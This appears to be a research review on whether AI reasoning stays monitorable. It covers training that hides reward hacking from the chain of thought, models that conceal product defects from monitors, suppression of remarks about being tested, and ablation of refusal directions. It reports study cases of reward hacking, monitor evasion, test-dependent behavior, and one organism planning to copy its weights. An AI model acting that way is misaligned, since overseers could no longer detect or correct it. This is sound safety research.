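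Indirect training pressure on a model's reasoning may matter more than accidental grading of it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models write out considerably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, largely because Anthropic's training has in effect optimized against it. He points to models that don't separate thinking from answering very strongly and sometimes think in the answer, where training grades it. He doesn't think the accidental grading was the main cause. The review of OpenAI's accident adds that developers sometimes train new models on the outputs of old ones, which could pass on the habit of leaving things out.

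Reward terms unrelated to misbehavior, such as the KL penalty in the replication study mentioned earlier, can also discourage a model from mentioning a behavior. At UK AISI, Golechha, Black and Bloom compared one training run with this penalty to one without it. Both models learned to exploit weaknesses in a coding environment, but only the one trained with the penalty gave reasoning that did not match what it did. A plausible explanation is that the original model rarely wrote about hacking, so each mention moved the text away from what that model would have written and lowered the reward. With so few runs, though, this evidence is only preliminary.

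Rewarding brevity has a milder effect. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to reason in fewer words, and had another model rate its reasoning from 0 to 4 for completeness and legibility. After 200 training steps, the average rating on a set of difficult science questions had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48.

Reading about monitors can even teach a model to conceal its behavior. Haskins and colleagues (2026) trained the same open model on invented documents that taught it to hide product defects from customers. They then added documents describing a monitor that read the model's reasoning and a threat to shut the model down if it was caught. None of the documents contained an example of disguised reasoning, and the training used no reward. In Anwar and colleagues' reproduction, the model denied a defect in 55.6% of the conversations where there was one, compared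 with 0.7% for the original model. A monitor caught only 39.5% of the denials. The first documents had taught the model to deny defects, but it came up with its own ways to make the denials harder to detect.

### How much there is to lose

A penalty can only remove mentions that a model would otherwise have made, and on some tasks models rarely mention the behavior anyway. In 2025, Anthropic gave models questions containing cues to particular answers and checked whether the models acknowledged using them. According to Turpin and colleagues, that study found that models can learn to exploit cues systematically during reinforcement learning and still seldom mention them.

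In one experiment, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on multiple-choice questions with cues such as a note that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. The cue always pointed to a wrong answer, and the training rewarded that answer. The reward did not penalize mentioning the cue. By the end of training, the model followed the cue more than 99% of the time and mentioned it in 11% of those cases, so 88% of all its responses followed the cue without mentioning it.

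At that rate, even suppressing every mention could only raise silent hacks from 88% to 99%. In Google's run, the model initially mentioned 88.8% of its hacks, so suppressing every mention would have multiplied the silent ones about ninefold. The skeptics are therefore right about only some tasks. A model can follow a cue without any reasoning, as Llama did, but a hack that it has to plan will probably leave more evidence in the text.

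Rare mentions can still be valuable. If a model hacks 1,000 times and mentions it in 11% of cases, an overseer gets 110 chances to discover that it hacks at all. Turpin and colleagues point out that catching one case makes it much easier to find the others, and that this advantage is lost if the model never mentions hacking. The loss would matter more to an auditor than to a monitor.

### Whether models could hide what they now need to write

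So far, the protection against difficult misbehavior has been that models need their written reasoning and have little control over it. In March 2026, OpenAI tested how much control they have by instructing 13 reasoning models to write their reasoning in particular ways. The models complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. Often a model wrote in its reasoning that it was failing to follow the instruction, then kept failing. OpenAI considered the low compliance good news because models that cannot shape their reasoning on request may also be unable to disguise it from a monitor.

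The range may not cover every developer's models. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong control over its reasoning, stronger than any current model's, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the test did not yet exist. He also says Gemini models generally have more control than OpenAI's.

A model with little control over what it writes may still learn to hide a behavior when it is penalized for mentioning it. Following an instruction requires the model to adjust its writing on the spot, whereas a penalty changes its weights over thousands of attempts, without the model having to intend anything. The Qwen model that hid nearly all its hacks had only 7 billion parameters. The tests of control are better evidence of whether a model could decide to hide something it had never been trained to hide.

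OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines how both kinds of protection change as developers build stronger models. It measures how well models can control their written reasoning and how well they solve problems without it. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at reasoning without writing, and some architecture changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over their written reasoning. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect proxies for monitorability but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

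In the example of the eight attempts, this makes silent tampering easier, and more common before training begins. A penalty that had little effect on one model could affect its successor much more, so the reassuring results of OpenAI's experiments on accidental grading may not hold for later models.

### Training models to mention their shortcuts

Developers can also train a model to mention the behavior. Turpin and colleagues did this with verbalization fine-tuning, before the reinforcement learning that taught Llama to follow cues. They collected answers in which a cue had changed the model's choice but the reasoning didn't mention it. Another model edited the reasoning to acknowledge the cue, changing as little else as possible, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama on the edited answers. This training used two kinds of cue, and the main figures come from five others.

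For comparison, they trained another copy of the model to ignore cues, mostly by showing it the reasoning it would have given without them. This method, bias-augmented consistency training, targets the behavior instead of the model's mention of it.

| Training before reinforcement learning | Mention rate, before → after | Silent hacks as a share of all responses, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% → 11% | 9% → 88% |
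| Training to ignore cues | 4% → 1% | 2.5% → 99% |
| Verbalization fine-tuning | 43% → 94% | 6% → 6% |

Training the model to ignore cues initially seemed to work best, because the model rarely followed them. Once following cues was rewarded, the behavior returned completely, but the mentions of it did not. This is a concern for the depth view because the training's effect on reports outlasted its effect on behavior. Verbalization fine-tuning did not reduce the behavior at all; the model followed cues as often as the others but nearly always reported doing so.

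The mentions also became vaguer and less useful during training. Early in reinforcement learning, they identified the cases where the cue mattered with a balanced accuracy of up to 77% (chance is 50%). This later fell to 57% as the model came to mention cues almost every time. Turpin and colleagues attribute the drop to their setup, in which the model nearly always hacked, so always confessing was nearly always correct. They would expect better accuracy with a more realistic mixture of cases. The held-out cues were fairly similar to the training cues. Turpin and colleagues also warn that on harder tasks, teaching a model to write about exploits might lead it to find some it would otherwise have missed.

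Anwar and colleagues avoid naming any particular misbehavior. Their method rewards reasoning that is informative about the output, whatever the output is. For each task, the model makes several attempts, and each attempt receives the score

log P(output | its own reasoning) − log [average of P(output | reasoning) over all attempts at the task]

divided by the length of the output. Suppose there are two attempts, one that tampers and one that doesn't. If their reasoning looks the same, the tampering code is equally likely after either, and the score is log 1 = 0. If the first attempt's reasoning mentions tampering, the code might be nine times as likely after that reasoning as after the other. The score before dividing by length is then log (9/5), or about 0.59. The training concentrates on the least informative attempts. It also limits how far the model can change which outputs follow a given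 piece of reasoning, so that it can't easily earn the reward by inventing a private code.

The results below come from applying the method to the Qwen model that had learned to evade its monitor. The last column is the hacking rate multiplied by the share of hacks the monitor missed.

| Model | Hacks | Correct solutions | Hacks caught | False alarms | Undetected hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 85% |
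| After | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 17% |
| After, without the limit on changed outputs | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 5% |

The version without the limit had the fewest undetected hacks, but about two thirds of its attempts were neither hacks nor correct solutions, and it set off far more false alarms.

Most of the improvement came from less hacking. The drop in hacking alone would have reduced undetected hacks to about 26% of attempts, while the change in detection rate alone would have left them at about 54%. Anwar and colleagues swapped reasoning between the old and new models and found that the new model did better mainly because it wrote reasoning that would also have led the old model to write correct code. Pressure that favors informative reasoning text can evidently reduce a behavior, although the same model had learned to hide its hacks under pressure from a monitor.

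The model that hid product defects improved more. Its denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of those that remained, up from 39.5%. Undetected denials fell from about 34% of conversations to under 2%. For the model trained to reason briefly, the method recovered 56% of the lost quality on the science questions while keeping 80% of the savings in length, but it recovered only 24% of the lost quality on a set of competition mathematics problems.

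The clearest sign that the reasoning itself became more informative comes from a model that nobody had trained to hide anything. On SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, the model behaved unsafely about as often after the training (22.8%) as before (21.9%). Balanced accuracy in predicting unsafe responses rose from 61.3% to 66.1% for one monitor that used the reasoning, and from 68.5% to 73.6% for a probe on the activations. These gains are modest, but a fall in unsafe behavior can't explain them.

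Neither method has been tested under a renewed penalty. Turpin and colleagues' reinforcement learning did not score the reasoning text, and they advise developers not to train against a monitor that reads it. Anwar and colleagues leave for future work whether their gains would last through further training or new pressure to evade a monitor, and whether the method works on failures that arise naturally in stronger models.

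## Suppressing a model's remarks that it is being tested

Penalizing a model's remarks about testing is less obviously a mistake than penalizing its remarks about shortcuts, which hides something worth finding. When a model writes "this seems to be a test" in its reasoning, the test may no longer show how the model treats real users, and a developer might hope to fix the test by stopping the model from thinking that way. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness", and call it "verbalized" when the model writes it down. If training removes only the remark, the model still behaves well because it recognizes the test, but the auditor no longer has any sign that it does.

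Auditors act on these remarks. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's report on the model's testing. Anthropic chose not to report full results from scenarios about blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes, because the model had often written that it was in a test. Anthropic also assumed that the model recognized the scenarios even when it didn't say so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because such remarks were so common.

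A drop in remarks about being tested is therefore hard to interpret. UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned an evaluation in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when the institute asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5%. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures to show that a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. The gap between spontaneous and prompted answers may overstate how often this happens, because a follow-up question can prompt a model to notice what it missed. *where we are on evaluation awareness* suggests that Anthropic's accidental training against written reasoning caused the shift. Opus 4.6 was one of the affected models, but much else probably changed between the two versions.

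### Two paths from recognition to behavior

A model can recognize a test from something in the prompt, such as a suspiciously convenient chance to misbehave. If it writes this down, reading its own remark as it continues may make it behave more carefully. Suppressing the remark would then also remove the extra care, and the test would measure the model's ordinary behavior. Alternatively, recognizing the test may cause the remark and the careful behavior separately. In that case, the model would still behave carefully if the remark were suppressed, but the auditor would no longer see that it had recognized the test.

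Suppose an auditor runs 100 scenarios. The model recognizes 60 as tests, says so each time, and misbehaves in none of them. It misbehaves in 12 of the other 40. The auditor can set the 60 aside and estimate that the model misbehaves 30% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test, assuming the two groups of scenarios are equally tempting. A developer then trains the model to stop saying that it recognizes a test. If the model behaved well in the 60 only because it wrote the remark, it now misbehaves in about 30 of the 100 scenarios, and the auditor gets the correct rate without setting any aside. If recognizing a test was enough to make it behave well, it still misbehaves in 12. The auditor can no longer tell which runs to set aside, and so reports 12% for a model whose real rate is 30%.

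A model's recognition that it is being tested can also affect its answer through reasoning that never mentions the test. For example, a model that suspects a test might write about professional standards, and that reasoning might change its answer. A filter that searches for the word "test" would miss this reasoning.

### Removing the remark from models with a known test behavior

When an ordinary model recognizes a test, nobody knows how it would have behaved otherwise. Researchers get around this with model organisms, which are models trained to have a known behavior. *Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalization?* describes one based on Llama Nemotron 49B. It learned from its training documents to add type hints to Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. Type hints, which are optional notes about what kind of data a piece of code expects, are harmless and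 easy to count. An excess of them shows that the model is acting on its recognition of the test, whether or not its reasoning mentions the test.

In one experiment, researchers told a simple version of this organism in the prompt whether it was in an evaluation or in deployment. It used type hints about 70% of the time in evaluations and 12% in deployment, and nearly all of the extra type hints were in responses that mentioned the evaluation. This pattern suggests that the remark caused the model to use them more often. The researchers then regenerated those responses until the reasoning no longer mentioned an evaluation. About half of the new responses still had type hints, compared with only about 25% when the researchers told the model to answer without reasoning. The rest of the reasoning evidently still made type hints more likely. The experiment was small, and its results varied a lot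 with the wording of the prompts.

In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams regenerated parts of the reasoning until they could detect no remarks about being tested. Their Nemotron model organism still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in evaluation-like contexts than in deployment-like ones. The remaining gap was 65.3 points in a smaller model organism based on Qwen3.5. An auditor who only counted remarks would have found no sign of this difference in either model.

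Regenerating text doesn't change a model's weights, but a developer who wanted to remove the remark would probably train the model to omit it. In 2026, researchers tried this on two model organisms with direct preference optimization, which shows a model pairs of texts and makes the preferred text more likely. Each pair contained the same reasoning with and without the sentences about testing. The researchers used roughly 500 pairs for each model, kept the organisms' test behaviors out of them, and measured the effect with test cues that the pairs didn't contain.

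One model organism was a version of the type-hint model. The other, based on Qwen3-32B, had a hidden drive to preserve itself, which it hid with excessive flattery when it suspected a test.

| In test-like conditions | Type-hint organism | Flattering organism |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions a test, before → after | 22% → about 0% | 99% → 67% |
| Shows its test behavior, before → after | 14% → 3% | about 86–89% throughout |
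| Test behavior with reasoning switched off, before this training | Falls to the deployment rate | Stays near 100% |

Suppression fixed the test for the type-hint organism but hid the problem in the flattering one. In test cases where it reasoned as if the situation were real, the flattering organism flattered the user 19% of the time before the training and 69% afterwards. In one response, its reasoning included a plan to copy its weights to a safer place, while its answer praised the user's thoughtfulness. Reasoning with misaligned intentions like this rose from 8% to 25%. An auditor would have lost evidence that the model recognized tests but gained evidence of its hidden goal.

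The results probably differ because the flattering organism's builders had trained it to flatter during tests even without reasoning. Before trying suppression, auditors could therefore switch off a model's reasoning and check whether the test behavior persists. But two organisms are too few to establish a rule, and the training damaged both. The type-hint organism left 17% of its responses unfinished, up from 3%, and the flattering organism left 12% unfinished, up from almost none. It is also unclear which of them, if either, resembles a commercial model that learned to recognize tests without anyone intending it.

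Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answers when it believes it is being evaluated. They did this with 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that behave this way. Further training on edited reasoning taught the model to leave both the sign and any mention of being evaluated out of its reasoning. When told in the prompt that it was being evaluated, the model added the sign to 94.3% of its answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. When told that it was not, it added the sign to 0.0%. Its reasoning seldom mentioned an evaluation in either case, so a model can at least learn to act on recognition that it doesn't write down. When the prompt didn't announce an evaluation, the model used the sign mainly on exam-like questions. The sign appeared in 99.7% of its answers to a multiple-choice knowledge test, but in only 5.0% of its answers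 to HarmBench.

### Whether writing the remark changes what the model does

*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* also added remarks about testing to the start of Qwen3-32B's reasoning where the model had written none. Ten of the 11 remarks shifted the model's compliance in the predicted direction, which is good evidence that the remarks themselves affect compliance. The direction depended on the remark. The model complied more often when it wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it wrote that the user was testing its boundaries. In responses where the model wrote such remarks unprompted, the gap was between 24 and 46 percentage points. A developer who suppressed both kinds of remark could see little change in average compliance because the two effects canceled out.

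Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, reports a similar effect in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025). Removing evaluation awareness increased covert misbehavior, and injecting awareness reduced it.

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* separates the two paths within one organism. It divides the difference between evaluation and deployment into one direction for recognizing the situation and another for choosing the action. Pushing the model's activations toward recognition increased its test behavior without a proportional increase in remarks, so recognition had some effect apart from the remarks. But when this was combined with ablation, writing the remark was found to reinforce the behavior. Suppressing the remark in a model like this would only partly repair the test. In the 100 scenarios, the measured rate of misbehavior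 would be between 12% and 30%, and the auditor could no longer tell which runs to discount.

A model's guess about what a test is for may affect its behavior more than recognizing that it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how AI agents on long tasks responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six models succeeded less often in OpenAI's evaluations than in comparable production situations, although models trying to look good on a test would be expected to succeed more often. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. The gap between evaluation and production was largest in the models that most often wrote down a wrong objective. These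 written remarks helped explain a misleadingly bad result, and suppressing them would have removed that explanation.

A newer model may react more strongly to being told that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in a test environment that offered a shortcut, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and come from a single environment. They also don't contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the added line hints at what the benchmark measures.

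### Steering away from recognition

Instead of training a model not to remark that it is being tested, researchers can change its internal activations as it runs, a method called activation steering. They replace the activations *a* with *a* + α*v*, where *v* is a direction associated with recognizing tests and α sets the strength and sign of the change. To find *v*, they can subtract the model's average activations on prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" from its average activations on prompts such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator". A negative α then steers the model away from recognizing tests.

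Steering doesn't change the weights, so an auditor can apply it during a test, compare the results with an unsteered run and then switch it off. Training a model not to make the remark also suppresses it in the copy that users receive and the one that the next auditor examines. Steering has this advantage even if it turns out to affect the processing behind the remark no more than training does.

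When Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its remarks about being tested, the model misbehaved more often, according to *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*. This is what one would expect if recognizing tests had been improving its behavior. In Opus 4.5, similar steering reduced the remarks but had little effect on misbehavior. The post speculates that Opus 4.5 relied less on the thought of a test as a reminder to behave well.

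A commenter on the post suggested instead that the steering direction might combine recognition of the test with other things, such as a willingness to write something controversial or an awareness of what influences the model's own decisions. Steering could then stop the model from mentioning the test while recognition still affected its behavior. In that case, the stable rate of misbehavior in Opus 4.5 would not show how the model acts when it doesn't suspect a test. The author replied that a direction built from contrasting prompts, not from examples of the model mentioning a test, should reduce both spoken and unspoken recognition.

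Heidari and colleagues built such directions for six open models. At its best layer, each direction distinguished evaluation prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. But the directions poorly predicted which prompts would draw a remark. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no better than for a random direction. The models seldom made such remarks, which limited how high the correlation could be. For the model that made the most, in 6.1% of its responses, even perfect prediction would give a correlation of only about 0.41. Pushing activations toward evaluation produced more remarks in the models the team steered, so a direction can cause remarks without explaining when they normally occur.

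Donnelly and colleagues' section sign helps test the commenter's objection because it doesn't depend on the model writing the word "test". They built the steering direction from the original model, before the sign had any special meaning. In real user conversations, steering toward deployment reduced the sign from 14.8% to 0.9% of answers, so steering affected more than how often the model mentioned tests. On the multiple-choice test, where the cues were strongest, steering reduced the sign only from 99.7% to 90.6%, while a sentence in the prompt denying that this was an evaluation reduced it to 0.1%.

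Steering can also change a model's behavior for reasons unrelated to whether it recognizes a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tried nine ways of steering Kimi-K2.5, a large open model. Of the four taken from Anthropic's published work, only a contrast between fiction and reality worked on this model, and it changed the model's harmfulness along with its awareness. If misbehavior increases under such steering, an auditor can't tell whether the steering revealed it or caused it. A new method shifted awareness in either direction and made the model less harmful at every steering strength, which also complicates comparison with the unsteered model.

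Another proposal is consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way whether or not the prompt contains signs of a test. A commenter on the Opus 4.5 post worries that the model would still notice the signs but learn to write reasoning as if it hadn't. Something similar happened to a model that Turpin and colleagues first trained to ignore answer cues. When later training rewarded it for following the cues, it almost always followed them and hardly ever mentioned them. The commenter suggests scoring only the final action, so the model can mention the test freely as long as it acts the same way. That avoids direct pressure on the reasoning, though pressure on a model's output can spread to its reasoning.

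### Translating activations into text

All of these experiments need a way to detect recognition that the model doesn't write down. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed one at Anthropic. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a single activation vector *h* and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to recover the vector. Training minimizes the average of

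‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

where *ĥ* is the reconstructed vector. The verbalizer does best by putting into words whatever helps the reconstructor most. Nothing in this objective requires the description to be true or even readable, so the researchers first fine-tuned both models on summaries of ordinary text. The finished autoencoders accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

The team applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6. For each transcript, they translated the activations at 50 random points in the model's responses and counted the model as aware if any description mentioned a test. The model counted as aware in more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten it never mentioned a test in writing. In ordinary coding sessions, the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations. Rewriting the test prompts to be more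 realistic lowered the percentage counted as aware or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations where the team tried it.

Steering also moved the measure in the expected direction, but this is weaker evidence because steering adds the evaluation direction to the same activations that the autoencoder translates. The descriptions could therefore change even if the model's belief did not, a problem the rewritten prompts don't have.

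In a blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 mentioned that it was being tested more often than the autoencoder detected this recognition, partly because 50 points are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. But even activations right next to a written remark did not produce descriptions that mentioned a test. An auditor therefore can't conclude that the model was unaware of a test just because none of the descriptions mention one.

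Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also showed that a commercial model's behavior can be affected by information that it doesn't mention, even when nobody has trained the model for the experiment. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector. The setup was artificial and fragile, and the original behavior did not appear through Anthropic's public interface.

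Other methods for reading activations have had mixed results. Donnelly and colleagues used the section sign to check whether three kinds could predict which prompts their organism would treat as evaluations. Across four sets of prompts, the best linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.66, the best activation oracle had 0.63, and the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words an activation is likely to lead to, had 0.72. On one of the four sets, all three were close to chance. Probes did better in Montoya and colleagues' work, at 0.81 and 0.71, but they seem to have had the easier task of telling evaluation prompts from deployment prompts, whether or not the model acted on the difference. Donnelly and colleagues did not test natural language autoencoders.

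Anthropic now reports models' unspoken awareness of being tested in its system cards. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools examined audit transcripts for that model, and in 43% of them the tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives little idea of how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic did describe the effects, calling them modest so far.

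Natural language autoencoders can also help auditors find a hidden goal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested them on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. It had learned about the supposed flaws, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, from invented documents describing a study at Oxford. An AI agent auditing the model succeeded if it discovered that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited documented flaws. Agents that could talk to the model and use the autoencoder managed this without seeing any of its training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a fixed set of learned features, didn't reliably help. The natural language autoencoder helped the agents find the common cause of the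 habits, but it did not help them find significantly more of the habits.

The choice of layer mattered in this audit. The successful autoencoder read activations from just before the model's midpoint, while others trained on a later layer described individual habits but not the cause. The descriptions often contain false details, so the researchers trust broad themes and repeated claims more than specifics. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, which makes the method practical for auditing selected passages but not for monitoring everything a model does.

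Nobody has yet shown how well the method works on a model trained not to mention tests. Because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the model, it might also avoid mentioning them. Auditors may be able to prevent this by starting the verbalizer from a version of the model saved before that training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually start from early versions, and they found in informal checks that an autoencoder built for one version of a model also works on others.

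## What remains inside a model when its refusals are removed

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A refusal is both a behavior and evidence that the model recognized the request as harmful. In many open models, researchers can remove most refusals by editing out a single direction in the model's internal activations, then check whether the model still recognizes harmful requests internally. Researchers know from the start which requests are harmful, but they have no independent way to tell when an ordinary model has recognized a test, so remarks about being tested are harder to study this way.

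### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged a model's activations over a set of harmful requests and over a set of harmless ones. The refusal direction *r* is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

*r* = (*μ*_harmful − *μ*_harmless) / ‖*μ*_harmful − *μ*_harmless‖

Directional ablation removes whatever part of an activation vector *x* lies along *r*:

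*x′* = *x* − (*x · r*) *r*

Suppose activations consisted of only two numbers, and averaged (7, 1) for harmful requests and (4, −3) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives *r* = (0.6, 0.8). At the harmful average, *x · r* = 7 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 5, and ablation gives (7, 1) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4, −3). This is the harmless average, which ablation leaves unchanged because it has no component along *r*. An unusual harmful request at (11, −2) moves to (8, −6), so it still differs from the average request in the remaining direction, which might encode its topic or language.

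Ablation therefore makes harmful and harmless requests look the same on average at the place in the model where the researchers computed *r*. They may still look different elsewhere in the model.

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing a single direction from the models' activations made them refuse far fewer of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous. Nothing in the request supported that reason, and the model gave it only because the researchers had changed its activations.

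These experiments do not establish what the direction represents. The models refused most of the harmful requests and few of the harmless ones, so the difference between the averages could reflect harmfulness, refusal or a mixture. If it reflected harmfulness, ablation would stop the model from recognizing harm, and an overseer could no longer detect that recognition inside the model.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

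In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished a model's representation of harmfulness from its representation of refusal by studying harmful requests that it accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They read the activations at the end of the user's request and again at the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting that precedes the reply. Accepted harmful requests resembled other harmful requests at the first position, but resembled other accepted requests at the second. The activations seem to reflect first whether the request is harmful, and slightly later whether the model is about to refuse it.

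Zhao and colleagues tested this by adding a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering the model along a harmfulness direction, computed at the end of the request, changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering it along the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No".

The second result is weaker than it looks. In the discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a commenter pointed out that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by making the model produce words it uses to refuse. "No" is one of those words, so the refusal direction would favor it however the model judged the request. The switch to "Certainly" is better evidence, since a push toward refusal words would have made that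 answer less likely.

A later replication produced good causal evidence for some models and doubtful evidence for others. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that steering along a harmfulness direction reversed 33% of answers in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed 23% at first, but none in a repeat that included random directions of the same size for comparison.

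Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests and found that the internal harmfulness signal hardly changed. This is less surprising than it would be after unlearning, because refusal training was not meant to remove knowledge.

### Three models before and after ablation

In September 2026, Reblitz-Richardson reported ablating the refusal direction in three open chat models from different developers. Before and after the ablation, the study tested whether a newly trained probe could distinguish morally loaded texts from neutral ones, and the models judged 48 moral scenarios by choosing between set answers.

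| | OLMo-3 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, before → after | 57.5% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 90% → 47.5% |
| Probe accuracy for moral content, before → after | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Correct moral judgments, before → after | 75% → 79% | 87.5% → 81.2% | 75% → 60.4% |

In OLMo and Qwen, refusals disappeared, but the moral content stayed readable and the models' judgments changed no more than expected by chance. The models still distinguished right from wrong, so the missing refusals would have been misleading evidence that they had lost this ability.

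After the ablation, Llama kept about half of its refusals and lost some of its judgment. Ablating random directions of the same size left its judgments at about 75%, so the loss came from removing this direction in particular. At half strength, the ablation had already lowered Llama's judgment by 8 points, while Llama still refused 90% of harmful requests.

The probe's perfect score is less informative than it seems. Reblitz-Richardson found that a probe for moral content in OLMo scored 100% at all 25 training stages examined, including stages before the model had learned to refuse. A probe that always scores 100% can't detect partial damage, so the perfect score in Llama doesn't rule out partial damage there. The probe also tested for moral content in general, which is broader than recognizing a harmful request.

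*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) measured recognition of harmful requests more directly. It tested four families of small models, each in three versions: the base model before chat training, the chat model, and the chat model with refusal ablated. A direction fitted to 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests separated new ones with an average AUROC of 0.982. The ablated models scored within 0.003 of the original chat models. Base models scored nearly as well, so the signal does not depend on refusal training.

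A direction fitted to a chat model also lost at most 0.003 when applied to the ablated copy. An overseer who had built a detector before the ablation could therefore have kept using it, and a newly trained probe would not have shown this. Ordinary chat training sometimes weakened a detector more than ablation did. In Gemma-3, with the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, a direction fitted to the base model caught 17.5% of harmful requests in the chat model. A direction newly fitted to the chat model caught 75.1%, so the information was still there but lay along a different direction.

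### Information a model contains and information it uses

A probe can succeed even if the model does not use the information, and it may be detecting something other than what its builders think. In Llorente-Saguer's data, every request from the main harmful source ended in a full stop, and almost none of the harmless ones did. Before Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation, a classifier that used nothing else reached an AUROC above 0.99.

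Differences in wording are harder to remove. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, trained probes to distinguish correct refusals of harmful requests from mistaken refusals of safe ones. The probes were almost perfectly accurate from the first layer, before the model had done much processing. Maskey and colleagues suspect the probes were detecting surface differences between the two sets of prompts.

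Where in the prompt a probe reads activations also matters. Llorente-Saguer fitted one direction to activations pooled over the whole prompt and another to those at its final token, where Arditi and colleagues look for refusal. The two directions were about 73 degrees apart, where 90 would mean they were unrelated. Removing the final-token direction lowered the AUROC at the final token by 0.19 to 0.40, much as the two-number example would suggest, but changed the AUROC for the pooled activations by at most 0.02. Both directions detect harmful requests, but the model doesn't necessarily use either one in its computation.

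To find out what OLMo uses, Reblitz-Richardson intervened on its activations. The method runs the model on two matched requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's money and one for help managing it honestly. It copies activations from one run into the other and measures how far the model's internal refusal signal moves. It then copies only the part of the activations that lies along a few chosen directions and checks how much of the effect remains. A parallel test applied the same method to moral judgment.

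| Moral directions copied | Share of effect on judgment | Share of effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

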